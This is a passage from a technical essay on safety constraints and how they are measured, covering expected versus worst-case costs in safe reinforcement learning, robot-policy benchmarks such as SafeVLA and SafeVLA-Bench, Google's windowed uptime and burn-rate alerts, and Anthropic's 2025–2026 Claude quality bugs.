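"Almost sure" means with probability 1. A state-wise constraint is a pointwise limit that every run must meet, here with zero tolerance. A limit on the expected cost at each step averages over runs instead, so the disastrous policy meets it at all 1,000 steps.

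Some of these constraints can stand in for others. With a cost of 1 for any violation, $\mathbb{E}[C]$ is the expected number of violating steps. The probability of at least one violation can't exceed the sum of the probabilities at each step, so

$$P(v_t > 0 \text{ for some } t) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} P(v_t > 0) = \mathbb{E}[C] .$$

A designer who wants at most 1% of runs to contain a violation can therefore set the budget to 0.01. This ensures the limit is met but can be much stricter than necessary, especially when violations cluster in a few runs. The policy with one disastrous run in 100 meets the 1% limit exactly, yet its expected cost is 1,000 times the new budget.

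When the budget is zero, every row of the table imposes the same requirement, because a quantity that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero with probability 1. This extends the equivalence that *FISAR* described for the zero-budget indicator cost.

However, a zero budget causes problems for Lagrangian training because $J_k - d$ can never be negative. The weight $\lambda$ therefore never falls, and it rises whenever there is any violation. The guarantee of Müller and colleagues also doesn't apply, because it requires a policy with a cost strictly below the budget, and no policy can have a cost below zero.

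CVaR lies between the expected cost and a multiple of it:

$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\alpha} .$$

A policy that meets a CVaR limit of $d$ therefore also meets an expected-cost limit of $d$, and at most a fraction $\alpha$ of its runs cost more than $d$. An expected cost of at most $\alpha d$ guarantees the CVaR limit. For the worst 5% of runs and a limit of 25, an expected-cost budget of 1.25 is enough.

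An almost-sure limit on the total can also be written as a limit at each step. Let $b_t$ be the budget left before step $t$, with $b_1 = d$ and $b_{t+1} = b_t - v_t$. The total stays within $d$ exactly when $v_t \le b_t$ at every step. The agent must then track $b_t$, much like the running balance in economic model predictive control, and it can likewise use up the whole budget in one burst.

Expected totals remain popular partly because they are easy to train with. Cost, like reward, is summed over steps, so reward minus $\lambda$ times cost is itself a reward that ordinary algorithms can maximise. A limit on the chance of any violation does not split into a sum over steps. Wachi and colleagues found that most work on such limits uses approximations or strong assumptions, such as known linear dynamics. Almost-sure constraints usually give more safety but less reward. They can also be impossible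 to meet, as with the heater's temperature limit when the cooler was too weak.

Guarantees for state-wise constraints usually depend on prior knowledge. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a constraint that a robot holding a glass may release it only over a stable surface. Many methods that aim to satisfy such constraints by the end of training use a safety critic, a second network that predicts whether an action will lead to a violation. One of these methods keeps sampling actions until the critic accepts one, but its guarantee fails if the critic is wrong.

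Methods that are safe from the start of training need more information, such as a model of the dynamics, an accurate simulator or a starting policy already known to be safe. Barrier functions, for example, require a model of how the robot will respond to its inputs. These methods also restrict exploration, so they may miss better policies outside the region they can prove safe.

### Training robots under a cost budget

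Vision-language-action models control robots from camera images and written instructions. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned one in simulated homes, using a Lagrangian method to keep expected total cost under a limit. (*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) is a separate benchmark.) The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both in a longer fetching task.

The cost covers five kinds of violation:

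- colliding or getting stuck in a tight corner
- hitting something the robot saw earlier but can no longer see
- damaging fragile objects near the target
- knocking over something in a precarious position
- touching dangerous equipment

Each violation has a cost of 1. When a violation depends on the robot's history, such as hitting an object that has gone out of view, only the last step of the violating sequence carries the cost. Zhang and colleagues left out severity because it depends on context. Broken glassware in a laboratory, for example, matters more than a dropped cup at home. A robot that breaks one dangerous object can therefore have the same total cost as one that bumps a door.

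The budget is 20% of the cost of FLaRe, a method that fine-tunes the robot for task success alone. For finding objects, FLaRe's cost was about 11.6 per run, which gives a budget of 2.3. Basing the budget on FLaRe avoids an arbitrary number, but it makes the limit looser wherever the unconstrained robot is more dangerous.

| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Mean cost, FLaRe | Mean cost, SafeVLA |
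|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Fetch an object | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

The cost summed over the three tasks fell by 83.58%, the figure Zhang and colleagues give in their abstract. Success rates rose slightly, whereas in Safety Gym the budget had reduced task performance. Subtracting the costs from FLaRe's reward instead worked less well, with a mean cost of 18.2 and only 45% success on the fetching task. During training on the object-finding task, SafeVLA's average cost usually dropped below the budget within about a million steps and stayed there, without the persistent swings in Müller's simulations.

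SafeVLA also improved the worst runs. Zhang and colleagues report that none of its test runs had a cost above 10 and that its highest cost was 1/35 of FLaRe's. These figures are hard to reconcile with a mean of 8.1 on the fetching task, so they may cover only an easier task. Still, a limit on average cost can lower the cost of the worst runs in practice. If a few terrible runs make up much of the baseline's cost, a policy can't cut the mean by 80% without improving some of them.

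Zhang and colleagues changed the colours, lighting and materials in the simulated homes, separately and all together. In all four tests, the mean cost of finding an object rose above the budget of 2.3, to between 2.5 and 3.2. These costs were still only about a quarter of FLaRe's cost in the original homes.

Later work has tried to make the limit stricter. *VLSA* (2025) argues that this kind of training treats safety as a soft objective and leaves nothing to enforce a limit while the robot is acting. It adds a run-time constraint layer that needs no training. *SafeDojo* (2026) still trains under cost constraints, but uses a video model to predict an action's future costs.

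Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, replace the sum of costs with the worst moment in a run. Let $\ell(s)$ be a safety margin that is negative when state $s$ violates the limit. The value of a starting state is

$$V(s_0) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \ell(s_t) .$$

If this value is negative, every policy will eventually violate the limit from there, and no number of safe steps can make up for the violation. A critic learns to estimate the value for the robot's current action. Training improves only the reward where the critic predicts that the robot can stay safe, and only safety everywhere else.

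The method still uses two averages. The critic takes the minimum over time but averages over random next states, so an unlikely disaster can still have little effect on its estimate when the other outcomes are better. The strength of the safety updates also depends on whether the mean total cost per run is above or below a budget.

Tayal and Nambi compared the method with SafeVLA on five simulated tasks, with 200 test runs per task. They report a 57% reduction in cost, but their per-task results give an average reduction of 47%, or 55% if costs are summed across tasks first. They count a run as successful only if the robot reaches its goal without any violation. By this pointwise measure, the average success rate rose from 37% to 50%.

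They also tried replacing the graded safety margin with a binary collision signal. On a tabletop reaching task, the mean cost fell from 3.5 to 1.2, but success fell from 45% to 25%. The binary signal gave no warning as the robot approached an obstacle, so the critic marked too many states as unsafe and left the robot too little room to do its task.

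## Worst-window availability in cloud services

Cloud companies also set a limit on how much their services can fail, usually by the month. A target of 99.9% availability over 30 days allows 0.1% of 43,200 minutes, or 43.2 minutes, of failure. The service can fail for all 43.2 minutes in one outage, or for 3.6 seconds in every hour, which most users would blame on a slow connection. As with other limits on an average, the longest permitted outage grows with the period, so the same target over 90 days allows a single outage of 129.6 minutes.

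*Meaningful Availability* (Hauer et al., 2020) compares a service that fails for 10 seconds at the top of every hour with one that fails for six hours at peak time once a quarter. Over 90 days, both are down for a total of six hours. Users can usually get past a 10-second failure by trying again, but a six-hour outage takes most of their working day. Hauer and colleagues, engineers at Google, designed a measure called windowed user-uptime to tell such cases apart, and the company adopted it for Gmail, Drive, Calendar and its other office applications.

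### Counting uptime user by user

Engineers first have to decide what counts as being down, because large services are almost never completely up or completely down. In one Gmail outage, for example, only operations involving attachments failed. Google's contract with its office customers counted the service as down when the user error rate was above 5%. The contract therefore measured how long the error rate stayed above 5% but not how high it went, so a rate of 5.1% counted the same as 99%.

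Another common measure is the success ratio, the share of all requests that succeed. It reflects severity, but it gives the most weight to the users who send the most requests. In one set of Google data, the most active 1% of users produced 62% of the events. Outages also change how many requests arrive, because some people stop trying while some programs retry constantly.

User-uptime counts time instead, and treats each user's requests as tests of the service. After a successful request, the service counts as up for that user until the next request. After a failed one, it counts as down. If the gap between two requests is longer than a cutoff, the user counts as inactive and the gap is left out. The cutoff is the 99th percentile of the gaps between requests, which for Gmail is 30 minutes. The total over all users is

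$$\text{user-uptime} = \frac{\sum_u \text{up}(u)}{\sum_u \big(\text{up}(u) + \text{down}(u)\big)} .$$

Suppose a user's requests succeed at 9:00, fail at 9:10 and 9:12, and succeed at 9:15 and 9:25, when the user leaves for the day. The service is up for 20 minutes and down for 5, so user-uptime is 80%, while the success ratio is 3/5, or 60%. If the user's software had retried every five seconds from 9:10 until just before 9:15, it would have sent 60 failing requests, and the success ratio would have been 3/63, or about 5%. User-uptime would still have been 80%.

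The success ratio can also overstate availability. Pinterest built its own version of user-uptime, and one of its engineers, Mukherji (2021), gives an example in which two of a user's three requests succeed but the service is up only a quarter of the time.

### The worst window of every length

User-uptime over a month is still an average, so windowed user-uptime repeats the calculation for every window length, from one minute up to the whole month or quarter. For each length $w$, it finds the availability $A$ of every window of that length in the period and keeps the lowest:

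$$\text{MCR}(w) = \min_{t_2 - t_1 = w} A(t_1, t_2) .$$

MCR stands for minimal cumulative ratio. One minus MCR is a worst-window average in which each minute is weighted by the number of active users. The calculation needs little data. Google stores running totals of up and down minutes and computes a window's availability from the difference between the totals at its start and end.

Hauer and colleagues plot the scores against window length for a full quarter. Availability is 99.991% over the whole quarter but 92% in the worst single minute. The curve stays low until the window reaches about two hours, then climbs quickly. This bend, or knee, shows that the worst episode lasted about two hours, since longer windows have to include healthy time on either side. If availability was close to 92% throughout those two hours and usage was even, the episode caused about four-fifths of the quarter's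 downtime. The software also records when each worst window starts, so engineers can go straight to the logs for that time.

The two services from the opening of this section have the same monthly availability. Service A is completely down once for 43.2 minutes, and service B is completely down for 3.6 seconds at the same point in every hour. With even usage, their curves pass through these values:

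| Window | Service A, one outage | Service B, hourly blips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0% | 94% |
| 10 minutes | 0% | 99.4% |
| 1 hour | 28% | 99.9% |
| 6 hours | 88% | 99.9% |
| 1 day | 97% | 99.9% |
| 7 days | 99.57% | 99.9% |
| 30 days | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Service A's curve has its knee at 43.2 minutes. Service B's curve reaches the monthly average within an hour but dips again between whole hours. For example, a 90-minute window can contain two blips, which lowers its availability to 99.87%, slightly worse than the worst single hour. Hauer and colleagues suggest using only window lengths that are powers of two to avoid such dips.

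Most people would prefer service B, but it would be useless for a job that needs an unbroken connection for an hour, because every such job would hit a blip. On service A, the same job, started at a random time, has only about a 0.24% chance of overlapping the outage. The right criterion for that user is a pointwise limit, one that holds at every moment of the job. Neither the monthly figure nor the worst-hour figure shows the problem.

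Google found the same contrast in production. In one month, Drive and the chat service Hangouts had equal availability, at 99.972%. Google rescaled its published curves to keep the true figures private, so only their shapes and comparisons are reliable. The Hangouts curve had a knee at four hours, which meant that a single episode had lowered its availability. Drive's curve had no clear knee, because its downtime came from short failures throughout the month. Hangouts' availability would likely improve the next month if the episode didn't recur, but Drive would continue to have the same amount of downtime until someone fixed the underlying cause.

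Comparing user-uptime with the success ratio revealed other problems. One Gmail customer with over 100,000 users had an unusually poor success ratio because a third-party program kept trying to synchronise a few very large mailboxes, though few people had noticed anything wrong. In another case, the comparison revealed a second fault within what looked like one long fault in Drive. Availability fell on day 4 of a 30-day record and recovered on day 26, but the two measures diverged on day 18, when an attempted repair had introduced the second fault.

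Google took about a year to introduce the measure across its office applications. It spent most of that time deciding which operations to count and whether users could notice if one failed.

### Burn-rate alerts

A curve of worst windows helps engineers after the month is over, but they also need to know about an outage while it is happening. *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of Google's site reliability workbook, explains how to derive alerts from a monthly target, called a service level objective (SLO). The error budget is the fraction of requests that the target allows to fail. For a target $s$, it is $1 - s$, or 0.1% when $s$ is 99.9%.

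The burn rate $b$ is the current error rate $e$ divided by that fraction:

$$b = \frac{e}{1-s} .$$

A burn rate of 1 uses up the budget exactly at the end of the period. If traffic is even, a window of length $w$ in a period of length $P$ uses

$$\frac{e\,w}{(1-s)\,P} = \frac{b\,w}{P}$$

of the budget. There are 720 hours in 30 days, so one hour at a burn rate of 14.4 uses 14.4/720 = 2%. For a 99.9% target, this means an error rate of 1.44%, which would exhaust the budget in 50 hours. Google suggests calling an engineer immediately at this point, or when the service uses 5% of the budget in six hours (a burn rate of 6). Using 10% in three days, a burn rate of 1, can wait for the next working day.

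Each alert fires when the average over its most recent window crosses a limit, so together the alerts check the worst windows of several lengths as new data arrives. The table compares simpler rules with Google's one-hour rule for a 99.9% target.

| Alert when the error rate is above | Time to detect a total outage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% over 10 minutes | 0.6 seconds | Up to 144 alerts a day for a service that meets its target |
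| 0.1% over 36 hours | 2 min 10 s | Continues for almost 36 hours after the repair |
| 0.1% in every minute for an hour | 1 hour | The outage has used 139% of the budget by then |
| 1.44% over 1 hour and over 5 minutes | 52 seconds | Misses slower losses, so it needs the other alerts beside it |

The third rule ignores brief disturbances by requiring errors to persist, but a single good minute resets the count. Google gives the example of a service that fails completely for five minutes out of every ten. A rule that requires ten continuous minutes of errors never triggers, although each failure uses almost 12% of the monthly error budget.

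The one-hour rule alerts only when both a five-minute window and an hour-long window trigger, so the loss must be significant and ongoing. On its own, the five-minute window, with a threshold of 1.44%, would trigger after about four seconds of total failure, when the service had lost only 0.17% of its budget. The hour-long window triggers only once the loss reaches 2%, but it can keep the alert going for most of an hour after the repair. With both windows, if 15% of requests fail for ten minutes, the alert starts after about six minutes and stops within five minutes of the repair.

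Shorter windows and lower thresholds detect faults sooner but cause more false alarms. Taking the worst of many windows also causes more false alarms as the record gets longer. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, describe a Microsoft monitor that reports an incident if more than 4% of calls fail within 60 minutes. They warn that shortening the window or lowering the threshold could produce more false alarms, which delay work on real incidents.

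Tuning this trade-off may not help much if the monitor is measuring the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues studied incidents at Microsoft from 2020 to early 2024 and found that 11.0% of monitor-reported incidents in generative AI services were false alarms, compared with 3.8% in other services. Yet people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% elsewhere. The monitors did worse on both measures partly because many of the services were still in development and partly because engineers had adapted the monitors from other kinds of software. In 14.5% of severe incidents, the model returned an answer with no error message, but the answer was poor or a content filter had malfunctioned. Users often had to report these incidents.

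Burn-rate alerts also need enough traffic. With ten requests an hour and a 99.9% target, one failed request uses 13.9% of the monthly error budget and triggers an alert. (Google gives the burn rate in this example as 1,000, but an hourly error rate of 10% is 100 times the allowed 0.1%.) Monitoring several small services together reduces such alerts but can hide the complete failure of one service. If a looser target allows 10% of requests to fail, the burn rate can never exceed 10, so the one-hour rule doesn't trigger even in a total outage.

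An alert may come too late to prevent severe harm, however well its thresholds are set. A 99.999% monthly target allows only 26 seconds of total failure, which is less time than many monitoring systems take to collect a measurement. Google advises preventing total outages by design, for instance by releasing a change to 1% of users first. If the change breaks everything for those users, it takes 43 minutes to use up the failure allowed for the month. The same precaution makes sense for an agent that could do irreversible harm.

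### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic had a long, uneven failure of this kind in August and September 2025, though it affected quality rather than safety. Three separate bugs caused some Claude models to produce weaker answers, stray characters and broken code.

One bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a different context window, which is the amount of text a model can process at once. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, according to Anthropic's postmortem. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the bug from 5 August to 4 September, with more impact from 29 August.

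These figures put rough limits on the average, assuming that traffic was even, the share stayed at 0.8% until 28 August, and it never fell below that afterwards. If only one hour reached 16%, the average over the 31 days was 0.82%. If every hour of the last seven days reached 16%, the average was 4.2%. The share in the worst hour was therefore between about 4 and 20 times the average. However, the figures count misrouted requests, some of which may still have received good answers.

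If Anthropic had measured misrouting against a 99.9% target, it could have detected the problem before the worst hour. An error rate of 0.8% is a burn rate of 8, enough to set off Google's six-hour alert after four and a half hours on the first day. At 16%, the burn rate is 160, and the one-hour alert would have fired in less than six minutes. The main problem was therefore the lack of a suitable signal, which a shorter window would not have fixed.

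A server can give a poor answer without reporting an error. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in services that run language models, calls such failures silent because they return the normal success code and pass standard health checks. User-uptime would count them as uptime. Calculating user-uptime requires a record of whether each request succeeded, and for a language model, that can require someone or something to judge the answer.

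Anthropic's evaluations scored answers but did not detect the decline. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A test that scores only the final result can therefore miss a bad step that the model later corrects. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made it hard to find examples to reproduce.

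The other two bugs made the pattern harder to recognise. One corrupted the output of Opus 4 and 4.1 from 25 to 28 August and of Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The other, a compiler error, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. InfoQ reports that the symptoms and rates differed between hardware platforms and that user complaints didn't point to a single cause, though they still helped Anthropic find the bugs. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* says the company planned more sensitive tests, continuous monitoring and better debugging tools.

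Outsiders can monitor a model continuously at very little cost, but they too may miss a partial fault. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 model endpoints (addresses through which customers use a model). They compared the probabilities each model gave to possible next tokens across consecutive 24-hour windows. Because they could not confirm a change, they set a very high threshold of at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average. In just over four months they found 37 suspected changes.

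This method works well for a lasting change that affects every request. A fault like the early misrouting would affect only one hourly probe in 125, or about one every five days, and averaging over 24 probes would dilute its effect. If the 16% peak lasted all day, the fault would affect about four of that day's 24 probes.

A worst window over all traffic can also hide a fault that affects only some users. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three more faults, in March and April 2026, in its coding agent and related products. In one, the software was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but it kept clearing reasoning on every later turn, so the agent forgot why it had made earlier choices. Each fault affected a different group of users at a different time, and together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic's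 evaluations again failed to reproduce the problems at first.

To detect the forgetful sessions, engineers would have had to calculate availability separately for sessions that had been idle, as Google does for individual large customers. Dividing sessions into more groups leaves fewer requests in each and creates more chances of a false alarm. Anthropic has since promised to test every change to the coding agent's standing instructions more broadly, and to gradually release any change that might make the model less capable.

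## Brief force violations by robot policies

A robot arm can crack a plate in a twentieth of a second. Retrying won't repair the plate, though it usually gets a Gmail user past a brief failure. Yet benchmarks for robot policies mostly record only whether the robot finished its task, so slamming a bottle into a shelf still counts as a success if the bottle ends up in the right place.

In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues rescored such runs for safety, judging each by its worst moment. SafeVLA had instead used a summed cost as a training constraint.

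### Scoring a run by its smallest margin

Fan and colleagues wrote their requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), which *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) traces to a 2004 paper by Maler and Nickovic. An STL formula combines simple conditions, such as "the contact force is below 200 newtons", with operators such as "always" and "eventually". A run either satisfies the formula or violates it. Fan and colleagues measured by how much using robustness, a graded score from Donzé and Maler's *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010).

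If $s_t$ is the force at step $t$ and $\tau$ is the limit, the margin at that step is $\tau - s_t$. The score for "always below $\tau$" is the smallest margin in the run:

$$\rho = \min_t \,(\tau - s_t) .$$

Suppose the force over four steps is 40, 90, 201 and 60 N, with a limit of 200 N. The margins are 160, 110, −1 and 140 N, so $\rho$, the smallest margin, is −1 N. An "eventually" requirement uses the largest margin instead, because its condition only has to hold at one step. When a run must meet several requirements, its score is the smallest of their scores.

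An "always" requirement therefore sets a limit that applies at every moment, and it also measures the severity of a violation. If the violation signal is the excess over the limit, then $-\rho$ is the signal's maximum in any run that breaks the limit. In a run that stays within the limit, $\rho$ shows how close the robot came to breaking it.

### Why some researchers average the margin

The smallest margin in a run is hard to optimise because it depends on a single moment. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, explain that improving the rest of the run doesn't change the score, so an optimiser gets little guidance. The solutions it finds can also fail under slight noise.

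*Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification* (Akazaki and Hasuo, 2015) uses averages for a different reason, to guide a search for inputs that make a simulated system, such as a car's transmission, break its requirements. If an airbag must open within 10 milliseconds of heavy braking, for example, the ordinary formula does not distinguish opening after 1 millisecond from opening after 9.99. An averaged score is higher for the faster airbag, so the search can identify which inputs bring the system closer to failure.

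In a plain average, positive and negative margins can cancel, so a run with a positive score may still have broken its requirement. Akazaki and Hasuo avoid this by keeping separate positive and negative scores. According to Mehdipour and colleagues, the averaged score in *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) has this problem, so the controller needs extra constraints.

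If a run violates an "always" requirement at any moment, Mehdipour and colleagues count every moment without a violation as zero and average the margins over the whole run. The sign of the score is therefore always right, but its size is still a time average. In a run of 300 steps with a 200 N limit, a contact of 500 N for one step gives −300/300 = −1 N, before they rescale the signals. A force of 201 N throughout the run also gives −1 N.

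Other variants account for duration. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) adds an operator that requires a condition to hold for a minimum total time. If the force must be below the limit for at least 297 of 300 steps, the score is the 297th largest margin, so the three worst steps do not affect it, however hard the robot hits something. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) lists many more, including one that combines a violation's size with its duration.

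### The Violation Severity Index

A margin in newtons can't be compared with one in degrees or millimetres, so Fan and colleagues convert each violation to a depth between 0 and 1. For a requirement with threshold $\tau$, they choose a severe anchor $s$, a value that is clearly far past the threshold. The depth is

$$d = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\max(0, -\rho)}{|s - \tau|}\right).$$

For contact force, the threshold is 200 N and the anchor is 400 N. A contact of 201 N has a depth of 1/200 = 0.005. A contact of 500 N would have a depth of 300/200 = 1.5, but the formula caps depth at 1, so the index does not distinguish 500 N from 5,000 N. The index rates the 500 N contact 200 times as deep as the 201 N contact, whereas a pass-or-fail limit treats them alike.

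Both force values are based on ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that work alongside people. It sets force limits for different regions of the body and allows twice as much force in a brief contact as in a lasting one. Fan and colleagues used that factor of two to set the anchor. Their simulations include no people, so they describe the thresholds as proxies, not as limits for certifying a real robot.

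A run's score is the depth of its worst violation of any requirement. The published figure for a policy, the Violation Severity Index (VSI), is the mean of these scores over all its runs. A policy that hits something at 500 N in one run out of 100 and has no other violations has an index of 0.01, the same as a policy that reaches 202 N in every run.

Dividing the index by the share of unsafe runs gives the mean depth of the unsafe runs, which is 1 for the first policy and 0.01 for the second. *SafeVLA-Bench* also defines this measure. On tabletop tasks, VLA-Adapter has the best index of any policy, at 0.104, and 18.0% of its runs are unsafe. Those unsafe runs therefore have a mean depth of 0.58, which is far from marginal. OpenVLA-7B has an index of 0.174 and a mean depth of 0.77, partly because its arm often touches itself, and self-contact always scores 1.

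### Unsafe successes

Fan and colleagues tested 24 vision-language-action policies on two simulated benchmarks. Eighteen policies did tabletop tasks from LIBERO, with 800 runs each, and nine did kitchen tasks from RoboCasa-365, with 900 runs each. Three policies did both, making 27 policy–benchmark entries. The scoring uses recorded signals and doesn't affect the robot's behaviour, so the success rates are comparable with other published results.

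There are eight requirements:

- three ceilings of 200 N on contact force, for the arm against furniture, a held object against furniture, and any contact
- no more than 5 mm of movement by an object that is not part of the task
- no more than 15° of tilt while carrying an object
- no more than 2 cm of slip in the gripper
- no more than 87 newton-metres of torque at any joint
- no contact between parts of the arm

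Each task uses only the requirements that make sense for it. For example, the tilt limit does not apply to putting a wine bottle into a rack, because the robot has to tilt the bottle.

Fifteen of the LIBERO policies succeeded in more than 90% of runs, yet 18% to 28% of their runs were unsafe. In the kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of each policy's successful runs broke at least one limit. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate there, at 81.9%, but 50.1% of its runs were safe. GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 had about half that success rate, and 52.0% of its runs were safe.

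Ranking policies by how often they are unsafe can also give a different order from ranking them by how severe their violations are. Of the nine kitchen policies, π0 had the fewest successful but unsafe runs, at 12.3% of all runs, but the worst severity index, at 0.318. It completed only 32.4% of its tasks, and a count of unsafe successes leaves out most of its unsafe runs because they were failures.

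Some violations may come from the task more than the policy. When robots moved an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run by each of the nine policies broke a limit. Either the policies all lack the same skill, or the limit is too strict for that task. Fan and colleagues do not settle which explanation is correct.

Safety labels can make a policy safer even when it already succeeds almost every time. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned such a policy on pairs of successful runs, one safe and one unsafe, that began from the same position. Its share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, while its success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Almost all the violations in the training data were displaced objects, so the result is weak evidence on whether the method would reduce hard impacts.

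### Short impacts and lasting displacements

The recordings have 20 control steps per second. The table shows how long violations lasted in runs that had one.

| Violation | Benchmark | Median share of the run | Median longest stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any contact above 200 N | LIBERO | 0.8% | 1 step (0.05 s) |
| Any contact above 200 N | RoboCasa-365 | 1.6% | 4 steps (0.2 s) |
| Displaced object | LIBERO | 31.1% | 42 steps (2.1 s) |
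| Displaced object | RoboCasa-365 | 19.6% | 47 steps (2.4 s) |
| Tilted load | LIBERO | 7.1% | 24 steps (1.2 s) |
| Tilted load | RoboCasa-365 | 17.0% | 57 steps (2.9 s) |

A time average can rank a brief, severe violation as less serious than a long, minor one. Suppose a robot hits a shelf at 400 N or more for 0.8% of a run. The depth is 1 during the impact, so the average over the run is 0.008, which would pass a limit of 0.01. Suppose another robot nudges a salt shaker 6 mm, and the shaker stays there for 31.1% of the run. The depth is only 0.2, but the average is 0.062, nearly eight times as high, so the run fails.

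The time in violation is also a poor measure of the harm from displacing an object. The signal is the object's distance from its starting position, and usually nothing puts the object back. The time in violation therefore depends mostly on how early in the run the robot bumped it.

Not all force violations are brief. In a tenth of the LIBERO runs that exceeded the force ceiling, the force was above it for at least 16.7% of the run. A robot that keeps pressing on a cupboard door may do a different kind of damage from one that strikes it once, but both would get the same score on the index if they reached the same peak force.

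Fan and colleagues also found that the margin did not usually shrink gradually before a force violation, so a monitor that waits for the force to approach its limit would probably have no time to stop the arm. Prevention would have to rely on something that changes earlier, such as the arm's speed or its distance from the shelf.

### Repeated violations and the choice of denominator

A worst-moment score is the same whether a robot causes one 500 N impact or twenty. *SafeManip*, by Huang, Vo Huynh and colleagues, counts repeats but doesn't measure their severity. It uses a logic related to STL in which every condition is either true or false at each step.

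Software converts each requirement into a small state machine that reads the run step by step. One requirement is that a robot must keep a stable grasp on an object until releasing it. In an ordinary monitor, an unstable grasp puts the state machine into a failed state that it can never leave, so the record can't show whether the robot recovered, how long the problem lasted or whether it happened again.

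Huang and colleagues therefore pair each requirement with a recovery condition. For the grasp, recovery means the object is steady in the gripper again or has left it. The software records the violation, waits for recovery and resets the machine so it can record another. Some requirements also need a deadline. A released object must "eventually" settle, but without a deadline that requirement could fail only at the last step of the run, leaving no time to observe a recovery. The monitor therefore gives the object five seconds to settle.

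On RoboCasa365, runs in which a robot broke the collision requirement averaged between 3.1 and 4.5 collision violations, depending on the policy. Most other kinds of violation happened only once in the runs where they occurred.

SafeManip measures repeated violations by dividing their number by the number of triggered events, which are moments when a requirement starts to apply, such as the start of a grasp. This prevents a robot from looking safe just because it barely moved. It also excludes requirements that are never triggered, as happened with six of the 20 detailed requirements on LIBERO. Counting those as passes would have made the policies look safer.

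The choice of denominator can reverse a trend. Between the simplest RoboCasa365 tasks and the long ones, violations per triggered event rose from about 0.03 to 0.075 and the share of runs with a violation rose from 12% to 60%, but exposure per triggered event fell.

In a hypothetical case, a short task triggers 5 events and spends 10 steps in violation, or 2 steps per event. A long task triggers 60 events and spends 60 steps in violation, or 1 step per event. The long task has half the violation time per event but six times the total, and the total would matter more to someone who has to live with the robot.

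The robot's own behaviour also changes the number of events. Failed runs triggered more events than successful runs on tasks of similar complexity, because the robot kept retrying, grasping again and bumping into things. If many of those extra events end without a violation, clumsiness can lower the number of violations per event.

A pooled rate can also hide changes in opposite directions. Huang and colleagues compared three ways of training the same model, GR00T N1.5. Success rose from 17.8% with the weakest method to 54.7% with the strongest, while violations per event stayed between 0.049 and 0.055. Between those two methods, unstable grasps fell from 0.044 to 0.025 per event, but failures to get an object or liquid into its intended container rose from 0.038 to 0.082. The pooled rate hardly changed because collisions and unsafe starts to an action made up 88% of all events, and their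 rates stayed nearly the same.

### How reliable is a peak?

A peak depends on a single measurement, so any error in that measurement directly affects the score. Fan and colleagues warn that MuJoCo, the physics simulator they used, calculates contact only once per step. MuJoCo smooths short, high impacts, and the recorded force is partly a product of the software. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a simulated robot passes through an obstacle between two time steps and no collision is recorded.

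A persistence filter can remove doubtful readings by ignoring violations shorter than some minimum. When Fan and colleagues counted only violations in which the force stayed above 200 N for at least two steps, 64% of the force violations on LIBERO and 30% of those on RoboCasa-365 disappeared. With this filter, the fifteen high-success LIBERO policies were still unsafe in 10–22% of runs, and 26–46% of successful kitchen runs were unsafe.

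Nobody knows how many of the deleted violations were errors. Some may have been real impacts that would break a glass, and others may have been harmless, since ISO/TS 15066 tolerates more force in brief contacts. The filter can't separate them because it ignores severity, so it deletes a one-step contact whether the force is 201 N or 500 N.

Averaging the excess force over the worst two-step window would distinguish the two contacts. If the force is below the ceiling on the steps before and after each contact, the average is 150 N for the first and 0.5 N for the second. The severe impact would still stand out, but so would a single false reading of 500 N.

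*SafeManip* has a much longer filter and no force threshold. It reports a forbidden contact only after more than 20 consecutive steps, or one second, so it misses a hard blow that lasts half a second but reports a light touch that lasts two seconds.

Huang and colleagues chose a 20-step filter because 90% of the contacts they measured lasted 20 steps or fewer. In an audit of human demonstrations, a human reviewer agreed with the monitor on all 100 cases, but agreement fell to 75% with a 40-step filter. Of the 100 cases, 81 were violations the monitor had already reported and only 19 were passes, so the audit is good evidence that the monitor raises few false alarms but weak evidence about the brief impacts it ignores.

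The force ceiling itself is open to dispute, and the results depend heavily on it. These are the average shares of safe runs when Fan and colleagues changed only that ceiling:

| Force ceiling | LIBERO | RoboCasa-365 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 N | 60.9% | 26.3% |
| 200 N | 78.1% | 49.1% |
| 500 N | 87.0% | 76.8% |

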